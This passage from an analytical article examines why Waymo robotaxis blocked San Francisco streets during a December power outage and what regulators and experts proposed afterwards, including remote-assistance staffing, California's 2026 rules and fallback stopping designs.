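Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He warned that thousands of robotaxis might block the roads in an earthquake.

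The timeline partly supports Koopman. Waymo waited nearly an hour after requests surged before it suspended service. It says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, so suspending service before the surge would have required it to act on the blackout itself. But management and software are harder to separate than Koopman suggests. Engineers wrote the rule that a car waits until somebody answers, and when there were too few staff to answer, that rule left cars blocking junctions.

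*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, focuses more on the fleet. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. He also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed what its staff can handle, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Smith labels his explanations for the December jams as speculation, including one that the cars rejected the advice they received.

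Smith also criticizes the industry's term for a safe state, "minimal risk condition". For years he has urged the committee that defines levels of driving automation to set a minimum standard for it. A level 4 vehicle is supposed to reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, as no human driver would, arguably belongs at level 3.

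### Waymo's reply and its software changes

Waymo called the outage a novel challenge. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. By the end of January it had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing the company apologised and said it had set up a form of triage and given its hotline staff more training.

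Sending fewer requests is probably the most effective of these changes, as the fleet of 1,000 shows, but it also removes a check. How much this reduces safety depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to cross, which Waymo doesn't report. If they nearly always confirmed the car's decision, the check mostly added delay. The blackout marker applies only to blackouts. An earthquake or a flood could fill the queue with other kinds of requests, so the general protection has to come from the alert, the triage and the number of staff.

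The company told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The event was foreseeable. In October 2025, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had urged regulators to make robotaxi companies join emergency simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### What regulators did in 2026

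California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars themselves, adopted new rules on 28 April. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV can also limit a fleet's size and where it operates. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

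The 30-second limit deals directly with the hotline. The two-minute order is harder to rely on in a blackout, because a car waiting for an assistant may be unable to leave. On 20 December the city messaged Waymo twice to avoid the area of the fire near Grant Avenue, and a car was blocking the street minutes later.

Companies must also report every "immobilization". California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines this as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when a person retrieves or drives the car. More than 96 per cent of the stops on 20 December would not meet this definition, because the cars eventually drove on. The reports would therefore include the abandoned cars but hardly any of the queue. The utilities commission collects data on two-minute stops, which would show the queue, but Waymo treats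 its regular reports as confidential and released the December figures as an exception. The Assembly's summary mentions no deadline for answering a car's request and no minimum number of assistants per car.

A state law signed on 30 September, SB 1246, goes further, but most of it takes effect in July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that companies will have to notify local governments of systemwide failures and provide technicians who can go to incidents in person. Cities will be able to penalise a company whose car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to developers in July about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering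 with emergency crews.

In November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. After that ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials called for more local control over driverless cars, as Murga reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

### Other fleets that stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and did not elaborate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. No one was hurt. So many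 cars in one fleet stopping at once suggests that a shared element failed, but it is impossible to say which one without a published cause.

San Francisco had further trouble on 4 July, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A stopped electric car still drains its battery while its computers run, so it can't stay in its safe state indefinitely. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November after cars stopped on flooded streets, a problem the blackout update would not have helped with.

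### Making the stop safer

A car can send its request before it reaches the junction. If it is travelling at 10 m/s and sends the request 100 metres ahead, the assistant has ten seconds to answer. If no answer comes, the car can pull in at the kerb short of the junction, and a car already in the junction can clear it before stopping. This would have kept many of the December stops out of the way of buses and ambulances. Kerb space limits this approach in a large fleet, because 829 parked cars at 6 metres each need about 5 kilometres of free kerb.

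A time limit on waiting would cap the queue. With 100 requests a minute and a limit of two minutes, no more than 200 cars can be waiting, however long the blackout lasts. About 40 cars a minute would then have to act without an answer, much as the Actuator in Microsoft's SOL framework stops waiting for a late prediction. Each car sent its request because its software was unsure, so it shouldn't cross just because no one replied. It could turn right and park instead, which is easier than crossing several lanes. This rule runs in the car, so unlike extra staff, it also helps when the mobile network is down.

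Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A second remote operations centre would protect against a power cut at the first and could add staff, but its answers might have to travel over the same mobile network.

She and Koopman also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. Such a condition could tie the number of cars to the number of assistants, but it would have to use the request rate in an emergency. The assistants who can answer 60 requests a minute can support 6,000 cars on an ordinary day, if each car sends one request per 100 minutes of driving. In the hypothetical blackout, when each car sends one request every ten minutes, they can support 600. A company could keep the larger fleet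 and withdraw cars from an area without power until its assistants can support the rest, but it would have to start before the queue forms, because the cars must cross dark junctions on their way out.
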